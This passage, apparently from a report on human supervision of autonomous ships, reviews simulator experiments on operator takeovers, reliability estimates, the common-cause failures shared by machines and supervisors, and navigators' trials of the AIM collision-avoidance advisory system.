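Better records are possible. After the Ovit grounded, Dover Coastguard arranged to record every case in which a ship entered the zone around the Varne Bank and an operator had to intervene, and to send these records to a national safety committee. Such a log includes errors that people corrected as well as those they didn't, at least when the error triggers the alarm. The makers of the Ovit's chart system changed their software so that nobody could switch off its logbook, as somebody had on the Ovit. Neither measure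 records the cases in which an officer looks out of the window, sees that the machine is wrong and turns the ship without reporting the error. Researchers can count those corrections too in a simulator, because they decide in advance how many errors to plant.

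## The Norwegian simulator experiment on taking control from shore

Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim asked 32 people to supervise simulated ferries from a control room. Each participant faced two emergencies, staged so that the researchers could count successes as well as failures. In the first, a handover, the automation detected a critical event and passed control to the operator. In the second, a takeover, the operator had to detect the event and take control. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole experiment. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed results for a collision scenario from the same experiment. This scenario appears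 to be the takeover.

### Two boats in a canal

The simulated ferry was a copy of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that NTNU built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. It crossed back and forth by itself at 3 knots, while 7-metre boats travelled along the canal at about 5 knots. The automation could avoid only one boat at a time. When the first boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass. This was the right response to that boat, but it put the ferry on a collision course with a second one. To prevent the collision, the participant had to press a button for manual control and steer clear with a joystick.

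Three views gave participants the information they needed. One showed all the traffic in the canal, another showed the surroundings of each ferry, and the third was for steering. Half of the participants also received a visible and audible takeover request. The other half had to notice the problem without one, so only their results are relevant to whether people catch silent errors. They still had a little help from routine notifications in the steering view, such as when a boat entered the ferry's detection range.

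The researchers controlled the time available by choosing where the second boat started. At 5 knots, a boat 20 seconds from a collision is about 50 metres away, and one 60 seconds from a collision is about 150 metres away.

### Five factors and 32 people

The experiment varied five factors, each with two settings. Participants were either navigators with a valid Norwegian licence (16 people) or regular video game players (16 people). They watched the automation for either 5 or 30 minutes before the trouble began, supervised either one ferry or three, and had a critical window of either 20 or 60 seconds. The fifth factor was help from the system, which Veitch and colleagues call decision support. This seems to be the takeover request that Cheng and colleagues call a pre-warning.

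Five factors with two settings each make 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so 32 participants are enough to put one person in each. The main advantage of this setup, called a factorial design, is that every participant contributes to every comparison. To measure the effect of time, the researchers compare the 16 people who had 20 seconds with the 16 who had 60. If both groups contain the same mix of navigators, gamers, ferries and warnings, those factors cancel out. The researchers then use the same 32 people to compare one ferry with three, and so on. Five separate experiments with two groups of 16 each would have needed 160 people.

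A factorial design can also reveal interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on the setting of another. For example, a warning might make much more difference to somebody watching three ferries than to somebody watching one. An experiment that varied only the warning would miss this. However, few people experienced any particular combination of settings, so the evidence about each combination is limited. And because each factor had only two settings, the experiment can't show where between 20 and 60 seconds people start to fail, or whether they could have managed two ferries.

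Random assignment supports causal conclusions about four of the factors. Researchers can't randomly assign skill, so any difference between navigators and gamers might come from age or something else that distinguishes the two groups.

### Who took control in time

Cheng and colleagues measured takeover time from when the hazard began to when the participant switched to manual control. They counted a takeover as timely if it came before the collision. This directly measures whether people acted on an error.

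The table shows the effect of each factor. The counts assume that the researchers divided the participants evenly among the combinations, and the approximate 95 percent intervals are based on those counts. The p-values come from Cheng and colleagues and refer to takeover time in seconds. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

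| Comparison | Timely takeovers | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds or 20 seconds | 16 of 16 or 10 of 16 | 38 (10 to 61) | below 0.0001 |
| Warning or no warning | 15 of 16 or 11 of 16 | 25 (−3 to 50) | 0.0072 |
| One ferry or three | 15 of 16 or 11 of 16 | 25 (−3 to 50) | 0.0353 |
| 5 or 30 minutes of monitoring | not published | not published | 0.1561 |
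| Navigators or gamers | not published | not published | 0.9937 |

Time had the clearest effect. The intervals for the warning and the number of ferries just include zero, although their p-values are below 0.05. This is possible because a time in seconds contains more information than a yes-or-no result. Both factors probably affect how fast people take over, but it is very uncertain from these data how many collisions a warning would prevent.

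The averages also hide an interaction. According to the published proportions, everyone with 60 seconds took over in time, whatever the other settings. The warning and the number of ferries mattered only when the window was short:

| With 20 seconds available | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry | 4 of 4 in time | 3 of 4 in time |
| Three ferries | 3 of 4 in time | 0 of 4 in time |

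The lower right cell is the most worrying result of the experiment, since a remote operator may well face several vessels, little time and no alert together. This combination is probably much harder than watching one ferry with a warning, but the cell contains only four people, and four failures out of four are compatible with a true success rate as high as 60 percent.

The paper is also inconsistent about how many collisions happened before takeover. Its proportions imply six, but its text mentions ten. Some of the other four may have happened with the 60-second window. The paper's results on how well people steered after taking over exclude those who had already collided. For people with 60 seconds and 30 minutes of monitoring, these results are given in sixths, although an even division would have put eight people in that group. If two of them had collided before takeover, the perfect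 score at 60 seconds would fall to 14 out of 16. Time would still have a large effect, but 60 seconds would no longer look completely safe. Veitch (2023) has published the raw data, so other researchers could check this.

### Taking control was not always enough

Three more participants took control but still collided. If the paper's count of ten earlier collisions is right, 13 of the 32 sessions ended in a collision. The button press shows that a person noticed something and decided to act, but not that they had a good plan or enough room to carry it out.

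Cheng and colleagues therefore also scored the distances to both boats. They set the minimum safe distance at 15.4 metres, the combined length of the ferry and one boat. Among people who had 60 seconds, only 25 percent of those who had monitored for 5 minutes and 33 percent of those who had monitored for 30 minutes stayed farther than this from both boats after taking over. Most people who acted in time still came uncomfortably close to at least one boat. Some of this closeness may have been unavoidable, since the canal was only 100 metres wide and two boats were nearby.

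The experiment did not measure needless interventions. Every participant in the collision scenario faced a real hazard, so someone who took control whenever a boat came near would have scored well for speed. The experiment can therefore show that people reacted, but not how well they distinguished an error from normal operation.

### Navigators, gamers and boredom

Navigators and gamers took over at almost the same speed on average, and skill had no significant effect on any of Cheng and colleagues' other measures. Eleven of the 16 navigators held the highest class of certificate, which covers ships of any size. Veitch and colleagues conclude that both groups brought useful skills and that neither outperformed the other.

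Seamanship may still matter to a remote operator despite this result. The task used a small ferry, a joystick and a computer-generated canal, which probably suited the gamers. Nobody had to interpret a cluttered radar picture, negotiate with another ship by radio or judge how a loaded hull would behave in a strong wind. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

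The account of this result changed before publication. In an earlier version of the paper, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) reported that skill did affect performance, depending on the number of vessels and decision support, and that gamers had the advantage. They also reported that monitoring time mattered, depending on time pressure. The final version describes the effects of monitoring time as minor. Interactions are hard to estimate from 32 people, and the conclusions can easily change with the analysis, so neither version is strong evidence about who makes the better operator.

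Longer monitoring made participants more bored, according to Veitch and colleagues, but had no significant effect on takeover time. It significantly affected their distances to the boats and whether they reported having a strategy. Not all of these effects were harmful. Among participants given 20 seconds who managed to take over, half of those who had monitored for 30 minutes kept a safe distance from both boats, while none of those who had monitored for 5 minutes did. These groups were so small that the difference may be due to chance.

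Cheng and colleagues also asked participants in interviews whether they had noticed the danger in advance. None of the five factors significantly affected the answers. People are not very good at remembering when they noticed something, especially after a collision, and Cheng and colleagues recommend a more objective measure.

### Real watches last for hours

Thirty minutes is a short time to test vigilance. Cheng and colleagues chose it because earlier psychological studies suggest that people stay alert for about 5 minutes and probably lose vigilance after 20 to 30. The experiment therefore ended at about the time vigilance is expected to lapse. A supervisor on a real watch may monitor for hours, in a month when nothing goes wrong.

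The participants had further reasons to stay alert. They knew they were in an experiment and had already dealt with one emergency before the takeover. The researchers also required them to keep monitoring the screens and made sure they could see and hear the takeover request. This was sensible if the aim was to study reactions, but real supervision can fail because the operator isn't looking or doesn't hear the alarm, and the experiment excluded both possibilities. The NTNU participants also didn't have 34 uneventful hours in which to get used to overlooking a warning, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did.

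Other differences may have made the task harder than real work. The participants had only brief training on an unfamiliar system, and a professional who used the same controls every day might respond faster. But skills fade when the automation works well and the operator rarely steers, so even an experienced operator may not have practiced taking over recently.

The simulator is another source of doubt. *Developing a video game for research and prototyping of unmanned maritime vessels* (2022), a master's thesis about what appears to be the same simulator, found that game design principles helped participants feel immersed in the role of remote operator. It also cautions that attention to the game must not reduce accuracy. Even a convincing simulator can give the operator a clearer picture than a camera on a wet mast would.

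These differences suggest that the success rates are probably higher than operators would achieve on a long, quiet watch. The comparisons may carry over better than the rates, because people in a real control room also need time to understand a situation, and there is no obvious reason a shorter window would affect them less. But the experiment gives no basis for saying that a professional with 60 seconds will nearly always succeed.

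### Twenty seconds on a ferry and on a cargo ship

Estimates for larger vessels are mostly longer than the short window. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites early experiments by Shyshova and colleagues on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that a takeover can take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, by Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, uses expert knowledge to examine how long an operator needs to take control of an ocean-going merchant ship safely. The survey estimates mentioned earlier run to minutes, but they allow for a person who is busy elsewhere, whereas the NTNU participants were already at the controls and watching.

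The vessels differ as much as the operators do. One way to compare them is by how many of their own lengths they travel in a given time. At 3 knots, the ferry covers about 93 metres in a minute, or 11 times its length. A 200-metre cargo ship at 12 knots covers about 370 metres in that time, less than twice its length, and needs almost six minutes to travel 11 lengths. By this rough measure, the 20- and 60-second windows on the ferry correspond to about two and six minutes on the cargo ship.

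This brings the experiment closer to the expert estimates, but the time a person needs to think does not grow in proportion to the ship's length. The cargo ship's operator has more time but also more to do. The ferry can stop within 40 metres, and stopping or backing away often works in a canal. A loaded cargo ship may travel more than a mile before it stops, so its operator usually has to turn, and must first check the water depth, the COLREGs and any other ships the turn might affect. If the operator takes three minutes to understand the situation, a manoeuvre that was possible at the start may no longer be possible.

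On the other hand, a cargo ship in open water can detect traffic many miles away. If an error is visible early, the operator has far more than a minute to correct it, as in the earlier example of two ships 20 minutes from collision. Errors are harder to correct when they become visible late or their cause is hard to find. The crew of the Manawanui had more than three minutes between the first failed turn and the first impact, but they acted on the wrong diagnosis. In the canal, the hazard was a boat in plain view, and switching to manual control always worked. A minute was enough there, but that is little evidence of how long an operator needs to find a fault in the automation itself.

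### Warnings before the limit

The takeover request is a simple version of a remedy associated with Thomas Porathe, who co-wrote the chapter on bridge watches discussed earlier. The automation continually assesses whether a situation is beyond its operational limits. If it is, the automation alerts the operator and requests a handover instead of continuing until it fails. Cheng and colleagues explain the idea with reference to Porathe's 2021 research strategy for autonomous shipping and to work by the engineer Mica Endsley.

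The experiment partly supports this. Among people given 20 seconds, seven out of eight took over in time with a warning, compared with three out of eight without one. But the experiment only compared one warning with no warning, in one scenario. It did not compare different wordings, an early notice followed by an urgent alarm, or different ways of briefing an operator who has been attending to something else. It therefore did not test Porathe's broader approach to alarms and handovers.

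Timing may be the most useful thing to test next. People who had 60 seconds and no warning did at least as well as people who had 20 seconds and a warning. If the automation can predict the problem 40 seconds earlier, the operator gets both the extra time and the warning. Earlier predictions will also be wrong more often, because some boats that seem to be on a collision course will turn away. Operators who receive many unnecessary requests may start to ignore them, as the officers of the Ovit probably did with their depth alarms.

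A takeover request also depends on the automation detecting the problem. The ferry could send one because its designers knew it could not handle two boats and because its sensors had detected both. If the sensors had missed the second boat, the ferry would not have sent a request, and the operator would have had to spot the problem by watching.

Cheng and colleagues suggest studying how often operators should update their picture of the situation, given how little time they may have to take over. They also suggest giving operators suitable secondary activities to keep them alert, an idea from research on automated cars. The experiment tested neither suggestion, and a secondary activity could also distract the operator at the wrong moment.

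### One operator and several ships

The NTNU result is a reason for caution about letting one person supervise several ships, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of supervising more ferries. Participants with one ferry had fewer than ten other boats in the canal, while those with three ferries had 15, so the heavier traffic may have caused some of the slower reactions.

Divided attention is still a plausible explanation. Participants with three ferries had to switch the main view between them, work out which was in danger and take control of it. Someone who looked at each ferry for ten seconds in turn could go 20 seconds without looking at a given ferry, which was the full length of the short window. The overview screens showed all three ferries at once and could have revealed the danger sooner, but only if the participant was looking at them.

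Earlier evidence suggests something similar but doesn't establish how many ships are too many. Man, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, asked six people to supervise simulated uncrewed cargo vessels from shore, using a prototype built on a full ship's bridge system. They collected performance data and participants' assessments of their own situation awareness, and found that perceptual limits remained a problem even when the technical components were assumed to be reliable. A sample of six can reveal such difficulties but is too small to give a dependable rate of missed errors.

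There appears to be no published replication of the NTNU experiment. Newer work has concentrated on design and operators' possible difficulties. NTNU's *ROC & human factors* lists a 2025 workshop paper by Felix-Marcel Petermann that uses insights from navigators and gamers to design controls for several vessels. Man and Persson set out to identify the main human factors challenges of remote operations centres for electric car ferries. Such studies can identify possible difficulties, but they can't measure how many errors operators would catch when watching one, two or three ships. To measure that, researchers would have to hold the traffic constant while changing the number of ships each operator watches, run watches of several hours, and include quiet periods in which the right decision is to leave the automation alone.

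## Estimating how often a supervisor would fail

Engineers who judge a ship's safety need to estimate how often its supervisor would fail, but nobody seems to have run the long experiments with several ships that would measure this directly. Engineers instead use human reliability analysis, which grew largely out of serious accidents at nuclear power plants. An analyst divides the operator's work into tasks, lists the possible errors in each and estimates how likely they are under conditions such as time pressure. Autonomous ships have too few accidents on record to estimate these probabilities from, so analysts use experiments or expert opinion. Cheng and colleagues used the ferry experiment at NTNU. *Human errors analysis for remotely controlled ships during collision avoidance* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the opinions of ten experts.

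### Listing the possible errors

Cheng and colleagues began with Human-System Interaction in Autonomy (H-SIA), a method that Ramos, Thieme and colleagues introduced in *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* (2019). The method starts with a flowchart of how a hazard can unfold. The ferry's flowchart begins with one or two boats on a collision course. The ferry cannot avoid two boats by itself, so in that case the path through the chart depends on whether an alarm sounds, whether the operator detects the boats, and whether the operator takes control and steers clear.

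The analyst then breaks these events into tasks for the person and the machine, side by side, and keeps splitting them until each task consists only of taking in information, deciding or acting, and its links to the other side are explicit. UCLA's *Concurrent Task Analysis for Autonomous Systems Safety* uses the term "interface tasks" for tasks where one side sends the other data, a request or a command. Marking them lets the analyst trace how a failure on one side spreads to the other.

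For the ferry operator, this produced seven possible errors:

| Possible error | Direct input from the ferry | How the experiment measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Does not monitor the screens | Sensor data | Not measured |
| Does not detect the danger | None listed | Interview |
| Misses the alarm | Alarm | Not measured |
| Does not press the takeover button in time | None listed | Simulator log |
| Misjudges the risk of collision | None listed | Distances to both boats at takeover |
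| Has no proper plan for avoiding the boats | None listed | Interview |
| Steers badly | None listed | Shortest distances after takeover |

The experiment did not measure the two errors that depend directly on what the ferry sends. The researchers made sure that both tasks succeeded, so the probabilities apply to a supervisor who has working screens and is looking at them.

### From errors to probabilities

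Cheng and colleagues linked the conditions to the errors with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes. The causes were the experiment's five factors, labelled experience, boredom (the monitoring time), task complexity (the number of ferries and the traffic), available time and advance warning.

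The researchers drew an arrow from a factor to a measurement only where the effect was statistically significant. Arrows run from available time, complexity and warning to takeover time, and from available time and boredom to the distances at takeover. Experience had no significant effect, so the network leaves it out. This rule keeps the network simple, but with 32 participants a moderate effect can easily miss the threshold, and the network then treats it as zero. The network also calculates takeover performance without using people's answers about whether they had noticed the danger in advance, so it is of little use for estimating whether a supervisor would notice a danger. The officers of the Royal Majesty failed at that step for most of their voyage.

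The probabilities in the network's tables are proportions of participants in the experiment. If one of four participants in a given set of conditions took over too late, the probability of a late takeover in those conditions is 25 percent. With half the operators in each condition, as in the experiment, the overall chance of a late takeover is about 19 percent. For operators with three ferries, it is 31 percent. The overall chance would also be 31 percent if the paper's other count, of ten early collisions instead of six, is right.

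The network also works backwards, from a failure to its likely conditions, by Bayes' rule:

P(three ferries | late) = P(late | three ferries) × P(three ferries) / P(late) = 0.3125 × 0.5 / 0.1875 ≈ 0.83

An investigator who knew only that a takeover came too late would raise the probability that the operator had three ferries from 50 to 83 percent. Cheng and colleagues give a similar example in which both the takeover and the steering afterwards fail, and the network puts the probability of three ferries at 85 percent, of no warning at 75 percent and of the 20-second window at 100 percent. But no participant could have failed in both ways, because anyone who collided before taking control never got to steer. The network allows the combination because its calculation of steering performance doesn't depend on whether the takeover succeeded.

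Available time had the strongest influence on every takeover result. Cheng and colleagues called a takeover adequate if it came in time and the ferry was still at a safe distance from both boats. In their network, the chance of this was 69 percent with 60 seconds available and 20 percent with 20 seconds. Boredom had the next strongest influence on adequate takeovers, followed by complexity and warning. For takeovers that came too late, complexity and warning ranked behind time, with equal effects according to the published probabilities.

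The results for steering after the takeover look worse. Only 12 percent of operators steered adequately, while 75 percent were rated inadequate and 13 percent failed. Only those who failed collided. An adequate rating required having a plan and keeping a safe distance from both boats throughout, so many operators rated inadequate still prevented the accident. Anyone using these probabilities in a safety calculation has to check which definition of failure they are based on.

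#### How far the numbers can be trusted

Some of the probabilities depend on one participant's result. The only failure rates above zero in the table for steering performance are 11, 25 and 100 percent. Three participants collided after taking control, so each rate must come from a single collision. The 100 percent rate, for people who had no plan and came too close to both boats, is based on one participant.

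The network also gives a late takeover zero probability when 60 seconds are available, because none of the 16 people in that group was late, but a true failure rate of up to about 20 percent could produce the same result. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a more cautious approach that uses the number of observed failures to calculate a range of plausible failure rates. That range includes rates above zero even when no failures are observed. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their small data set makes the probabilities uncertain and expect to update them with more data.

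The overall rate of 19 percent also depends on the even mix of conditions, which the researchers chose for the experiment. If only one hazard in ten left the operator 20 seconds and the rest left 60, the same tables would give a late-takeover rate of just under 4 percent. A network is most useful for recalculations like this, because an analyst can enter the conditions expected at a particular remote operations centre. This requires knowing how often each condition occurs there.

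### What ten experts ranked highest

Zhou and colleagues studied ships that a remote operator controls while a crew remains on board. They extracted nine collision avoidance tasks from Chinese accident reports on conventional ships, then asked the experts which errors could occur if a remote operator carried out those tasks. Seven of the experts were academics and three were ship's officers, including a captain with 15 years at sea. This produced a list of 14 errors in the perception, decision and execution stages.

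Zhou and colleagues ranked them by adapting failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that traditionally multiplies three ratings for each failure: how often it occurs, how severe it is and how likely it is to escape detection. The product can be misleading because, on a scale of one to five, a frequent but harmless error (5 × 1 × 2) scores the same as a rare but catastrophic one (1 × 5 × 2). Zhou and colleagues instead let the experts spread their confidence over five levels for each rating, then combined the three ratings into one distribution of risk using a set of rules.

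A score from 0 to 100 summarises that distribution. For confusing information on the screen, the combined judgement was 1 percent very low risk, 24 percent low, 43 percent average, 28 percent high and 4 percent very high. The five levels count for 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 points:

0.24 × 25 + 0.43 × 50 + 0.28 × 75 + 0.04 × 100 = 52.5

The table shows the five highest scores and two lower ones that concern attention.

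| Rank | Error | Stage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uncoordinated interaction with the system and failed handover | Decision | 70.0 |
| 2 | Lack of emergency experience and errors in judgement | Decision | 61.2 |
| 3 | Confusing information on the screen | Perception | 52.5 |
| 4 | Poor seamanship and incorrect operation | Execution | 51.8 |
| 5 | Failure to identify ships on the route | Perception | 50.6 |
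| 8 | Failure to maintain continuous supervision | Execution | 47.0 |
| 10 | Failure to listen to alerts | Perception | 37.4 |

The decision stage scored 58.7, about ten points more than either other stage. Zhou and colleagues conclude that poor coordination between operator and computer at this stage is pivotal. They suggest that operators may not understand what the system does, or that the system may communicate badly with them. On these ships, the operator may also need to hand control to the crew when a situation becomes too complex, and it may be unclear who is responsible for what. They recommend clearer screens and a standard procedure for transferring control.

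The score combines how often an interaction fails with how severe the failure is and how hard it is to detect. A rare error can therefore score highly, and a score of 70 does not mean that the interaction fails 70 percent of the time. Zhou and colleagues checked that the scores rose when they raised the inputs, which shows that the calculation is consistent but doesn't test whether the experts were right. Remotely controlled ships were still in trials, so the experts probably had to extrapolate from conventional ships and simulators.

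The experts ranked experience of emergencies second, while experience made no significant difference in the experiment, which compared licensed navigators with gamers on a small ferry. These results don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different kinds of experience. Neither shows whether a remote operator who has practised emergencies would catch more errors than one who hasn't.

The experiment measured what people did, so it supports a causal claim such as "a shorter window led to more late takeovers", at least for that task. It provides no evidence about errors that the researchers excluded or never staged. Experts can identify such errors, including lapses in supervision and badly handled transfers to the crew, but their opinions are weak evidence of how often these happen. A sensible programme would use experts to choose which errors to stage and experiments to count how many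 people catch them.

Some analysts convert expert judgement directly into a probability. *A hybrid human reliability analysis approach* (2024) estimates human reliability in remote ship operation at 0.888, or a failure rate of about 11 percent. Expert opinion is not precise enough to justify three decimal places. A single average also hides the effect of conditions, which was large in the ferry experiment.

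### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose that a supervisor notices 90 percent of the machine's errors, understands 90 percent of those he or she notices, and acts in time on 90 percent of those he or she understands. Out of 1,000 errors, the supervisor notices 900, understands 810 and corrects 729:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

About 27 percent of the errors go uncorrected, although each step looks fairly reliable. Raising the success rate of every step to 95 percent would still leave 14 percent uncorrected. To correct 99 percent of errors, the supervisor would need to succeed about 99.7 percent of the time at each step.

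Multiplying the percentages is valid because each one applies only to the errors handled successfully at the previous step. A study that gives every participant an alarm mostly measures whether people understand the error and act on it, so using its success rate for the whole chain would leave out the errors that nobody notices.

Now suppose the machine's error comes from faulty sensor data that also feeds the supervisor's display, as in the earlier example of two ships on a collision course. If the supervisor rarely compares the track with the view from a camera or window, the chance of noticing the error might fall from 90 to 20 percent. With the other two steps unchanged, the supervisor would correct only 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 16 percent, of these errors and leave about 84 percent uncorrected.

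### Why the failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose that the machine mishandles 1 percent of encounters with other ships, or 100 in 10,000, and that the supervisor, tested with accurate displays, fails to correct 27 percent of errors. The two rates can be multiplied only if the supervisor is just as likely to fail when the machine's sensor data are wrong. In that case, both would fail in 0.27 percent of encounters, or 27 in 10,000. The table uses these figures to show what happens if some of the machine's 100 errors come from wrong sensor data that also feed the display.

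| Machine errors that share faulty data with the display | Uncorrected errors in 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Half | 55 |
| All | 84 |

Multiplying the two rates understates the number of uncorrected errors by half in the middle case, and by more than two-thirds in the last. The correct calculation multiplies the machine's failure rate by the supervisor's failure rate when the machine has failed.

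Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out this problem for doctors who read breast X-rays with a computer that marks suspicious features. If neither influences the other, the chance that both miss a feature is:

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses) + covariance

The covariance measures whether the two tend to miss the same cases. It is zero if their failures are independent, positive if cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other.

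The supervisor's average failure rate can look almost normal even when machine errors and supervisor failures have a large covariance. In the middle row of the table, if the data are faulty only in the 50 encounters where they cause a machine error, the supervisor's average failure rate over all 10,000 encounters is 27.4 percent, compared with 27.1 percent with accurate data. Multiplying this rate by the machine's average error rate still gives about 27 in 10,000, but the covariance adds another 28, so a company could measure both averages very accurately and still report about half the true risk.

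Covariance can also arise without shared data. A small wooden boat in heavy rain may be hard for both the tracker and a person viewing a camera image to pick out, even if they use separate sensors. The machine can also influence the person. Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers would search the same way once they had seen the computer's marks. A supervisor who takes the absence of an alert to mean that the ship is safe will look less carefully in the cases where the machine has missed something.

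Engineers have met the same difficulty with backup equipment. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report in *Modelling software design diversity* that separately developed versions of a program have been found not to fail independently. *The impact of diversity upon common cause failures* gives an example of a system with three components. If their failures were independent, each could fail 1.8 percent of the time and the system would still meet its target, but when common causes are taken into account, each would have to fail less than 0.5 percent of the time.

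Repeated checks by people can also fail for the same reason. The officers of the Royal Majesty read the GPS screen roughly thirty times after the signal failed. If each reading had given them an independent 10 percent chance of noticing the warning letters, they would have had a 96 percent chance of noticing them at least once. All three officers more likely missed the letters because they shared a habit of waiting for the loud alarm than because they were unlucky, and if so, the later readings added little protection.

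This also means that a supervisor can be valuable without being very reliable overall. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers a person who finds 80 percent of hazards and an AI assistant that finds 70 percent. If their failures are independent, 6 percent of hazards escape both. Depending on how their failures overlap, though, that share could be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent. A supervisor with a separate camera who is good at spotting what radar misses may therefore prevent more accidents than a better navigator who sees only the fused track.

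Designers can reduce the overlap by giving the supervisor a source of information that the machine doesn't use. It is harder to keep the supervisor's judgement independent of the machine's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software development, argues that people become less independent of a machine as they see more of its output. It recommends that they form a judgement before seeing the machine's answer and regularly practise without it. Either precaution would take some of the supervisor's time, and there may be little available when a ship is on a collision course.

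Where a common cause remains, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* recommends including it explicitly in the calculation. For a ship, this requires an experiment that feeds the same false position to the collision avoidance system and the supervisor's display, then counts how many people notice. The NTNU participants' screens showed both boats accurately, so their results apply only to the kind of error in the table's first row.

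## Navigators judging manoeuvres proposed by a machine

The NTNU participants who got no warning had to find the danger themselves. A navigator who receives a proposed manoeuvre knows that the software has detected something, and has to judge whether its answer is right. The navigator can err by letting a bad manoeuvre go ahead (a wrong acceptance) or overruling a good one (a wrong rejection). A trial can count these errors only if someone has established which proposals are bad, and few maritime trials have done so.

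### Nineteen navigators and Wärtsilä's advisory system

Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), made by the technology company Wärtsilä, suggests changes of course or speed to a navigator who remains in control. In late 2020, 19 Swedish navigators tried it in a bridge simulator at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. The group included seven final-year students, four Chalmers instructors, three working officers and two pilots. *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial.

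Each participant sailed three scenarios of about 25 minutes, set in waters off Anholt, Fehmarn and Halland. Every scenario involved three ships, each steered by a different participant, in good visibility and calm weather. Participants sailed some scenarios with AIM and others without it, but never the same scenario both ways.

AIM showed its preferred manoeuvre as a blue line on a separate screen and offered alternatives. A "play ahead" function showed where the ships would end up if the navigator followed a suggestion and the others kept their course and speed. The researchers set AIM to keep other ships at least half a mile away and to look 24 minutes ahead. Both settings affect the advice. For example, looking further ahead produces an earlier suggestion with a smaller turn, so changing this setting can change whether the suggestion matches the navigator's own judgement.

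Before each run, the navigators wrote down what they planned to do. Their plans matched AIM's preferred manoeuvre in 40 of 55 cases (73 percent). In 17 of these the two were almost identical, and in the other 23 the navigator planned the same type of manoeuvre but later. There were only 33 individual runs with AIM, so the 55 comparisons must include navigators who sailed without it. The figure therefore shows how often AIM's calculations matched a navigator's plan, not how often AIM persuaded navigators. The report is also unclear about whether navigators saw AIM's advice before writing their plans. In one place it says the researchers switched AIM on afterwards, but elsewhere it lists AIM among the information navigators could use for planning. If some had already seen the advice, that may have raised the agreement.

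To find out when navigators followed AIM, Weber and colleagues compared the plans with the ships' tracks and, in doubtful cases, watched recordings of the AIM screen. They judged that AIM had probably influenced 11 of 29 runs, had no influence on 16, and might have influenced the other two. They counted an influence as probable when the navigator departed from the original plan and did what AIM suggested. In all 58 runs for which they compared plan and track, only seven navigators made a completely different manoeuvre from the one they had planned, so at least four of the 11 must have adjusted their plan rather than abandoned it. The researchers did not score whether these changes made the ships safer.

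The advice contained no planted errors either, so the trial can't show how many people would have rejected one. The most doubtful suggestion came in the Halland scenario, where a ship called Alpha was overtaking one ship and meeting another, Bravo, head-on about 12 miles away. AIM's preferred manoeuvre for Alpha was a turn to port, although the COLREGs require ships meeting head-on to turn to starboard. On Bravo's bridge, AIM suggested a turn to starboard. If both navigators had followed this advice, the ships would have turned towards the same side and created a new crossing situation.

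Only one participant had considered the port turn. Weber and colleagues do not call it simply wrong, because it kept Alpha away from the land to starboard and the head-on rule may not apply at 12 miles. They also point out that what most navigators on Alpha did might itself violate the COLREGs. Without an agreed right answer, nobody can say whether it was wrong to ignore AIM here.

### What the navigators said about relying on it

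Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) interviewed the participants in groups after the runs. *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* reports that participants liked AIM best when it confirmed their own plan. One compared it to a "buddy" and another to a co-pilot. When an early suggestion conflicted with their plan, they tended to dismiss the system, and some called it potentially dangerous. When early suggestions matched their plan, they seemed more tolerant of later ones that didn't.

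Automation bias could plausibly develop this way. After a few correct suggestions in easy traffic, a navigator may be less inclined to check the next one in difficult traffic, even though the earlier ones are a poor guide to whether it is correct. But the evidence comes from interviews, and the trial did not measure whether early agreement led anyone to accept a bad suggestion later.

The participants worried that less skilled officers would take shortcuts, and several called AIM a "black box" that they would hesitate to trust. One said that a navigator "must not be afraid to say that AIM is wrong".

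Some navigators also misunderstood the purpose of the manoeuvres that AIM displayed. It showed one even when their ship had to stand on. This was a last resort in case the other ships failed to give way, with a suggestion to hold course for at least 15 minutes first, but it confused some of the navigators. Others thought a 360-degree turn meant for emergencies was an ordinary option, because the screen didn't label it. A navigator could wrongly accept such a manoeuvre even though the software had calculated it correctly.

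### Why agreement is a poor score

How often a supervisor agrees with the machine is easy to measure but is a flawed basis for judging the supervisor, as an experiment with students shows. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 72 psychology undergraduates steered a ship on their own computers with help from an aid called Caskade. On 32 trials the ship had to turn, and the students had eight seconds after Caskade's recommendation to choose a manoeuvre. The researchers made Caskade recommend the wrong direction on four of these trials. The students knew that Caskade was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

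Suppose two students each follow the machine's advice on 28 of the 32 trials, or 87.5 percent of the time. One follows all 28 good recommendations and rejects the four bad ones, making no mistakes. The other follows all four bad recommendations and rejects four of the good ones, making eight mistakes.

How often people agree with an aid can still show some of their mistakes if the aid's reliability is known. In an earlier experiment that Pharmer and colleagues summarise, students followed 71 percent of the recommendations of an aid that was right 87 percent of the time. They rejected 29 percent, but only 13 percent were wrong, so at least 16 percent of all recommendations were good ones that the students rejected. The figures do not show how many bad recommendations they accepted.

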